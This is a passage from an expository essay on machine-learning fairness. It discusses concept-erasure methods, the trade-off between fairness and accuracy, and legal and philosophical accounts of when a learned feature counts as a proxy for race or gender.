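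The proof assumes that all the information worth keeping is independent of the group. This rarely holds for gender or race. Occupation, for example, is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues simulated violations of varying strength and found that small ones did little harm.

### When the group is correlated with the task

Suppose a disease affects 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men in a dataset, and a score averages 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, regardless of sex. The score therefore averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. LEACE requires these averages to be equal. Subtracting 0.6 from every woman's score would achieve this, but ill women would then average 0.4 and ill men 1. Average scores would differ by sex among patients with the same diagnosis, and ill women would be harder to distinguish from healthy men.

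He and colleagues prove that, in general, if the task and the attribute are correlated, a representation that keeps any linear information about the task cannot simultaneously hide the attribute from linear classifiers in the whole population and among people with the same task label. They tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube and 11 per cent of the others.

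| | Unaltered | LEACE | Tube erased within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The figures are AUROCs. LEACE lowered performance most for linear classifiers, the only kind it prevents from recovering the erased information. Erasing the tube separately within each diagnosis avoided most of that loss and made the tube about equally hard to detect. On the celebrity photographs, this variant had a clear advantage only for strongly correlated attributes, whose rates differed between groups by more than roughly 11 percentage points. The recorded rates of effusion for White and Black patients in Boston differ by about that much, so the variant might help little there.

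### The cost of equal decision rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that for any classifier that gives positive decisions at the same rate in two groups (statistical parity), the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the true answer is positive.

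The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the base rates are 30 and 10 per cent, and the model makes positive decisions for a share s of each group. A model cannot label 20 per cent of people positive when 30 per cent are, without getting at least 10 per cent wrong. The first group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between s and 30, and the second group's is at least the distance between s and 10. These distances add up to at least 20 percentage points:

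| Positive decisions in both groups | Minimum error, first group | Minimum error, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |

At least one group has an error rate of 10 per cent or more, whatever the groups' sizes, so a high error rate in a small group can be missed in the overall accuracy. If the first group makes up a tenth of the population, a model that follows the top row could be wrong for a fifth of that group and still have an overall error rate of 2 per cent.

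The bound rules out a perfect model, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy an imperfect one must lose. If a model's error rate is 15 per cent in both groups, the two rates already add up to 30 points, so the bound alone does not force the model to get worse. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) aims for equal error rates across groups instead of equal rates of positive decisions, which avoids the conflict with perfect prediction.

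Requiring both kinds of equality is much more costly. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that if base rates differ, features with the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome at all. For a yes-or-no decision, they derive the limit

sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ (ε + ρ) / difference in base rates

where ε is the gap between the groups in positive decisions and ρ is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and in false-positive rates. With base rates of 30 and 10 per cent, a model with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent in both groups makes positive decisions for 28 and 16 per cent. That 12-point gap is the smallest possible for a model this informative. Closing it while keeping error rates equal would require a model that flags healthy people as often as ill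 ones.

### Biased labels and changed conditions

In a related argument about medical images, Jones and Glocker claim that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data resemble the training data. They call removal effective if it takes away information that an ordinary, ideally trained model would have encoded, and harmless if the new representation predicts the test labels as well as the full image does. An ideal model encodes the group only if this helps to predict the training labels. If the test data follow the same pattern, the group also helps to predict the test labels, so removing it does harm. This may be why earlier comparisons on such data found no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

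Real models often encode race without needing it. Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of race from chest X-ray models with almost no loss of accuracy. Under Jones and Glocker's definition, this removal would not be effective. It also gave little reason to expect that the models' decisions had changed.

Their argument does not apply if the training labels are biased or if the model will be used under different conditions. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds for biased labels, but some of the errors it counts may be correct predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of both groups are ill, but doctors have missed two-thirds of the cases in the second group, so its recorded rate is 10 per cent. A model that correctly identified every ill person would disagree with the records for 20 per cent of the second group, and those disagreements would count as errors.

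Jones and Glocker tested the effect of biased labels by marking a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy before training. When a network could easily identify the group, the disease model learned the false pattern and became less accurate for that group. When the groups were hard to distinguish, the disease model mostly applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled patients to everyone.

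One study compared ordinary training with fair representation learning under three kinds of bias and tested the models on unbiased data. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when the groups were easy to distinguish, but made predictions worse for both groups when they were hard to distinguish. Race was easy to distinguish in two chest X-ray datasets, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95, while sex was hard to distinguish in one collection of eye photographs, with an AUROC of 0.64.

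Removing group information would be harmful if a group's lower recorded rate of disease reflects less disease, and possibly helpful if it reflects missed diagnoses, but the recorded rates do not show which. Tests under changed conditions offer better evidence for removal. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested models at other hospitals, adversarially trained models had the smallest error gaps between groups on average, although some gaps remained.

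### Statistical guarantees

Defenders of fair representation learning accept that it reduces accuracy and try to control how much unfairness remains. Luo and colleagues let the data producer choose the largest acceptable gap in positive decisions between groups and the confidence that no later model will exceed it. Their method learns a representation from one part of the data and trains an adversary to predict the group from that representation. It then applies the adversary to the rest of the data to calculate a confidence limit for the gap. If the limit exceeds the acceptable gap, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a representation.

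This works because the model with the largest possible gap is the one that best identifies the group. For two groups of equal size, the gap is

gap = 2 × accuracy − 1

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the attacker predicted the group with 56 per cent accuracy, so a later model using the same representation could make positive decisions at rates 12 percentage points apart for the two groups. The original adversary's accuracy of 49 per cent would have suggested a gap of only 2 points.

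Luo and colleagues train their adversary after fixing the representation, so it doesn't have to adapt to a changing encoder. The guarantee still depends on the adversary being as good as any a data consumer could build, and on future data resembling the test data. In experiments on three datasets, each of six competing methods either exceeded the chosen limit at least 10 per cent of the time or predicted less accurately. The main guarantee covers statistical parity, so it does not prevent a model from missing more ill people in one group than in another.

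### Better data and corrected outputs

Changing the training data can reduce how strongly a model encodes a group, but seldom removes the encoding entirely. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) randomly swapped the words in 75 gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", throughout Wikipedia and trained new vectors. Swapping them half the time changed the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to …" from "nurse" to "dr", but "he is to strong as she is to …" still gave "weak". Names and other words that imply gender had preserved much of the pattern. Projecting out the gender direction changed both answers.

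Elazar and Goldberg's results allow a direct comparison. They also built a dataset in which one racial group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. The table shows how accurately an attacker then identified race:

| Training data | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment correlated with race | 73.5% | 60.6% |
| Balanced | 64.5% | 56.0% |

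Adversarial training removed more group information than balancing did, and combining the two removed the most. But better data can fix problems that removing group information cannot. If a hospital scans one group at a later stage of disease, or records that group's diagnoses less accurately, only new scans or corrected labels can supply the missing information.

Correcting a model's outputs makes better use of its information than removing group information from its representations. Matsui Smola and Smola compared three kinds of fair encoder, including Zemel and colleagues' original method, with separate thresholds for each group on two income datasets and COMPAS. Most of the encoders predicted far less well than the theoretical limit for their level of unfairness, while the thresholds reached that limit over much of its range. However, the rule draws each threshold at random, so two people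 from the same group with the same score can get different decisions.

LEACE and similar methods need group labels only while researchers fit them, whereas separate thresholds for each group need labels at every decision. A data producer can also apply these methods before anyone has chosen a task. Both properties make removal most useful for representations that many organisations share. Removal still cannot make every use of a shared representation fair, because Matsui Smola and Smola cite a proof by Tosca Lechner and colleagues that no representation that allows accurate predictions is fair for all tasks.

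## When a learned feature counts as a proxy for race or gender

Nearly every feature that helps predict whether people will do well in a job or repay a loan correlates at least slightly with gender or race, and several weakly correlated features together can predict either category better than any one of them alone. A developer who removed all the correlated features would have little left to predict with, so somebody has to decide which ones to treat as if they were the category itself. Philosophers and lawyers call these features proxies, but they disagree about what makes a feature a proxy.

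The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a model that predicts which applicants will succeed as software engineers and lowers the scores of graduates of women's colleges. In an invented version of this case, 300 women and 700 men apply, and the model is not given their sex. One learned feature responds to wording typical of CVs from women's colleges, such as the names of their societies. It is active for 30 applicants, all of them women, and lowers their scores.

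### Correlation and predictive value

Everyone the feature marks down is a woman, but it misses 270 of the 300 women. Its correlation with sex is only 0.27, and guessing an applicant's sex from it gives an AUROC of 0.55. Anyone who defines a proxy by strength of correlation therefore has to say which measure of fit matters and how strong the fit must be. The US Supreme Court faced a similar mismatch in 1979, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs, and about 98 per cent of veterans were men. The Court declined to treat this as sex discrimination, partly because the non-veterans included men as well as women.

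In 2020, the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed a different test, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the category. Suppose managers rated 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women they had hired as successful, whichever college the women attended. If past hires had the same mix of people as the applicants, 40 per cent of women's-college graduates got a good rating, compared with 54 per cent of everyone else. The feature therefore helps the model predict ratings, but it is a proxy because it adds nothing if the model already uses sex as an input, since the graduates were rated as highly as other women. A ban on using sex would achieve little if it allowed features that are useful only because they reveal sex.

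Because of the word "only", this test excludes features that predict mostly, but not entirely, through their link to sex. If 35 per cent of the graduates got good ratings, perhaps because their colleges taught less programming, they would still differ from other women by 5 points. The feature would then not count as a proxy, although sex would still account for about three-quarters of the 19-point gap between the graduates and everyone else.

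In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal philosopher Hellman (2025) compares a case where the test succeeds with one where it fails. A life insurer is not allowed to use genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it indicates the genes, so the test correctly identifies it as a proxy. A bank's model has no data on applicants' race but uses their postcodes, and as a result rejects Black and Latino applicants more often. Postcodes also predict repayment through wealth and income, so the test doesn't identify them as a proxy for race, even though many people would call them the standard example of one.

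### Intention and past injustice

In *Feeney*, the Court asked whether the legislature had chosen the preference "because of" its effect on women or "in spite of" it. On this view, a proxy is a feature that somebody selects in order to pick out members of a group. The hiring feature is not a proxy in this sense, because the model learned it during training and nobody intended to exclude women. Hellman points out that almost no machine learning system would use proxies by this standard.

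What a variable predicts can be evidence of why someone uses it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status but notices that changes of surname and numbers of joint accounts reveal who is divorced. The bank may use these variables as long as it doesn't mean to exclude divorcees. But if a variable correlates strongly with a protected category and contributes little to any lawful goal, it is hard to believe that the bank is using it innocently. An employer who keeps the women's-college feature after learning that it helps the model only by revealing applicants' sex would face the same suspicion.

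Under historical accounts, whether a feature is a proxy depends on why it picks out the people it does. Postcodes are proxies for race under such an account because housing discrimination helped create the correlation. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in a 2025 paper that Hellman discusses, requires a causal chain that begins with acts of discrimination against the group, but doesn't require a present correlation. The women's-college feature plausibly qualifies, because women's colleges developed when many universities refused to admit women. The Facebook group probably doesn't, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even if nobody had ever discriminated against them.

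| Test | Women's-college wording in hiring | Postcode in lending | Facebook group in insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates strongly with the category | Depends on the measure | Yes, where housing is segregated | Probably |
| Predicts only through the category | Yes, if graduates do as well as other women | No | Yes |
| Chosen in order to select by category | No | No | No |
| Past injustice explains the link | Plausibly | Yes | Probably not |

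Hellman makes a related argument that using a feature can compound an injustice that others have already done to people. If the managers' ratings reflected prejudice, a model that marks down women's-college graduates carries that prejudice into the next round of hiring. Hellman considers this a moral reason against the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it. The argument also applies to many decisions that don't involve proxies. A bank that turns down people with low incomes may compound past discrimination even if everybody agrees that income is relevant to lending. The argument therefore works better as an objection to using certain features than as a definition of a proxy.

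### Hellman's two questions

Hellman thinks people really do use the word "proxy" in all these ways, so examples cannot show which account is correct. The useful question is when a decision based on the feature should face the same demand for justification as a decision based on the category. Using a proxy in this sense isn't always wrong, because even a decision based on sex can occasionally be justified.

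Whether a learned feature counts as a proxy for race or gender depends partly on what discrimination is. Suppose an employer, Jack, sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because he is Black, and hires Jane instead. Jack has discriminated if it is enough that Jamal's race caused the decision, but not if race must be one of Jack's own reasons. Requiring such reasons rules out nearly all proxies in machine learning, because a model has no reasons of its own, although Hellman leaves open whether some computations resemble acting for a reason. The causal view is compatible with any of the accounts in the table.

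Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman argues that it protects race and sex because treating people differently by these traits is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. On this view, a feature is a proxy if the category causally influences the decision through it and using it expresses much the same thing as using the category. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley College uses a proxy for sex because people understand Wellesley as a place for women. Postcodes are a less clear proxy for race, and whether they count depends on the public memory of lenders refusing whole neighbourhoods. A university's preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students, because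 it doesn't demean anyone in the way that selection by race can.

This account suits features that people recognise. A direction in a model's representation usually has no public meaning, and may combine dozens of phrases that nobody has noticed. If such a direction excluded the same 30 women as an explicit rule against Wellesley graduates, the women would lose the same jobs, but it is unclear whether the direction would express anything. Hellman could reply that the exclusion acquires a meaning once someone discovers it, but then a feature's status would depend on whether anyone had audited the model.

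### Bias without a stored rule

Johnson's earlier paper *Algorithmic Bias* explains why there may be no recognisable feature to find. In one example, a program guesses whether people are good with computers. It places everybody on a line by age, finds the five people in its training data who are closest to a new person, and gives the new person the label that most of those five have. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will classify a new older person as bad with computers too. Its code contains only a rule for measuring distance, and nothing that amounts to "older people are bad with computers". Johnson calls such a bias truly implicit.

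Replacing age with trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65, would produce similar results without mentioning age. A hiring program could compare each CV with the five most similar past CVs. If those belonged to women with poor ratings, it would give a low score without representing women or any belief about them. A search for a "women make worse engineers" feature would find nothing, much as the autoencoders in the mortgage study found no recognisable race feature. Changing the CV and checking how the score changes would still reveal the bias.

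Blocking one proxy leads a program to use the next best, and Johnson argues that blocking them all tends to make decisions less accurate. For example, a philosophy department that wants to hire fairly may hide applicants' names and rely on publications. But women write only 14 to 16 per cent of the papers in philosophy journals, although they make up about 25 per cent of the faculty, so publication counts also disadvantage them. If the department ignores publications, it gives up a reasonable measure of academic success. Johnson adds that past injustice also shaped what counts as success, so accuracy is not a neutral standard here. She concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

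The size of this trade-off varies. It was close to zero when Kim and colleagues removed the linear trace of race from chest X-ray models. In the hiring example, the feature adds no information beyond sex, but an employer who is also barred from using sex would predict the managers' ratings somewhat less accurately without it. If the ratings were prejudiced, removing the feature would not make the employer worse at predicting who can do the job.

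### Whether sex is separable from its effects

A common causal test of discrimination is to consider what would have happened if only the applicant's sex had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this test relies on a mistaken view of what sex is.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst holds the department fixed and changes the sex. This assumes modularity, meaning the analyst can change one causal link without altering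 the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. They compare it with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass help make Catholicism the religion it is. They aren't effects of a separate trait, so nobody can measure the effect of being Catholic while holding them constant. Similarly, fewer women apply to mathematics departments because people treat mathematics as a male subject, and this treatment is part of what it means to be a woman in that society. If sex were only a bodily trait with no social meaning, like attached earlobes, rejecting people for it would be arbitrary or unkind, but it would not be the special wrong that discrimination law addresses.

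In the hiring case, a causal test that held the college fixed would compare a woman from Wellesley with a man from Wellesley, and might find no effect of sex. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, this result would miss the point, because a degree from a women's college is part of what marks its holder as a woman. A model that used this feature would already be acting on sex, not on a stand-in for it. That does not make every such use wrong, and they say that a moral theory still has to determine which uses are.

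The history of racial classification gives this argument some support. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, in which the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Punjab, was a white person. Caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace were supposed to determine his race, whereas a developer today would treat them as separate variables that only correlate with race. The article concludes that methods meant to remove the effects of race from a model's inputs are paradoxical, because they try to separate race from the criteria by which officials assigned it.

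It also argues that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy. American courts have recognised location and ancestry as proxies but refused to recognise pending criminal charges and certain hairstyles that are strongly associated with race. Developers now make similar choices when they decide which inputs to exclude, but they receive less scrutiny than judges. Checking only a model's outputs still requires somebody to decide how large a racial difference is acceptable.

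### A defence of causal tests

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race and sex are socially constructed but deny that this rules out causal tests. They begin with a bird that pecks at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Both explanations describe the same cause at two levels of abstraction, so a causal test doesn't have to change the redness while keeping the object crimson.

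An alignment is a rule that maps detailed values to general ones, such as crimson and scarlet to red. It is causally consistent if changing the detailed value and then translating it gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the general value. Race or sex can be a general variable made up of names, education, appearance and other details. A change in sex then always involves a change in some of these details, as the theory of social construction implies.

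Perfect consistency is rare, so Mossé and colleagues also allow an approximate version, in which the average effect of the details is close to nearly all of their individual effects. Suppose an auditor edits women's CVs one detail at a time. Replacing a woman's first name with a man's leaves the score unchanged, removing "women's" from the name of a chess club adds 1 point, and replacing a women's college with a mixed one adds 8. The average is 3 points, which describes none of the edits well, so "the effect of sex" is a poor summary of this model. The summary would be accurate if each edit added about 3 points. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments suggest that real models can be closer to this consistent pattern, because a direction derived from names also reduced the gap between colleges.

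The alignment makes the disagreement explicit. An analyst who counts the college as part of sex will conclude that sex lowered the graduates' scores, and one who treats it as a separate qualification may not. Mossé and colleagues admit that choosing between these views requires a moral judgement. They have therefore answered the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination, but they have not settled which details to include, and the hiring case depends on that choice.

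Singh and Wodak (2024) avoid the problem by explaining discrimination through people's attitudes to race instead of through race itself. If an employer rejects a white applicant whom he mistakes for Black, the applicant's actual race can't be the explanation, and they argue that cases without a mistake should be explained the same way. A model can make similar mistakes, such as marking down a man because his CV mentions teaching at a women's college. But a model presumably has no attitudes, so the account would have to refer to its representations instead. Mossé and colleagues consider this kind of answer inadequate in any case.

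### European and American law

European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group. An employer can defend a neutral rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but there is generally no such defence for direct discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose that discrimination through a proxy is direct if the feature is linked closely enough to the characteristic to stand in for it (capacity) and the decision depends on the feature (use). These tests resemble the distinction between encoding and reliance, though a good probe score would not be enough to pass the capacity test. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argue in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*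 that some algorithmic cases belong in a third category.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data, such as face images, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, and the ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The ban doesn't cover the hiring model, because a CV is not biometric data. However, the Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

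European data protection law restricts the processing of data on racial or ethnic origin much more tightly than data on sex. As an exception, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as racial or ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones.

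In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits both disparate treatment, which roughly corresponds to direct discrimination, and disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a group and is not necessary for the job. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order could not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue.

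A disparate-impact test is poorly suited to catching the women's-college feature. Suppose the applicants are 700 men and 300 women, 30 of whom graduated from women's colleges, and the model rejects those 30 and selects 20 per cent of everyone else. It selects 140 men (20 per cent) and 54 women (18 per cent). A federal guideline from 1978 treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate here is nine-tenths of the men's, so an employer could exclude every graduate of a women's college and still pass.

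American law also limits how an employer can correct such a model. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Separate thresholds for women and men would probably break this rule if a court treated the model's score as a test result. The rule applies less clearly to a developer who uses sex only during training, for example to erase a direction, and then scores everyone with the same model.

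In a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman quotes, Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria which function as proxies are unlawful if someone chooses or uses them in order to favour or disfavour people because of a protected characteristic. The memorandum follows the intentional account and applies it to attempts to help a group as well as attempts to harm it. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law forbids neutral means of increasing diversity, and Hellman thinks it does not.

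### Finding a proxy without the data

Most of these tests require information about sex or race that a developer may not have. Checking whether the women's-college feature predicts success only through sex means comparing the graduates with other women, so the developer must know who the other women are. European law allows the collection of data on race only under strict conditions, and American creditors generally cannot collect it. A developer who avoids collecting such data may comply with privacy rules but be unable to find out whether the model discriminates.

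Auditors can partly avoid this by writing pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or a college. This method needs no data about real applicants, but it finds only the signals the auditor thinks to change. Auditors can cover more signals by estimating each applicant's sex or race from a name or address, but this adds errors and creates the kind of inferred label that privacy rules are meant to limit.

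An audit can also create legal risk. An employer who discovers the feature and keeps it can no longer claim ignorance, and one who removes it to hire more women has taken sex into account. The safest reason for removing it is that it doesn't help identify good engineers, but showing this requires a measure of job performance that doesn't depend on the managers' ratings.
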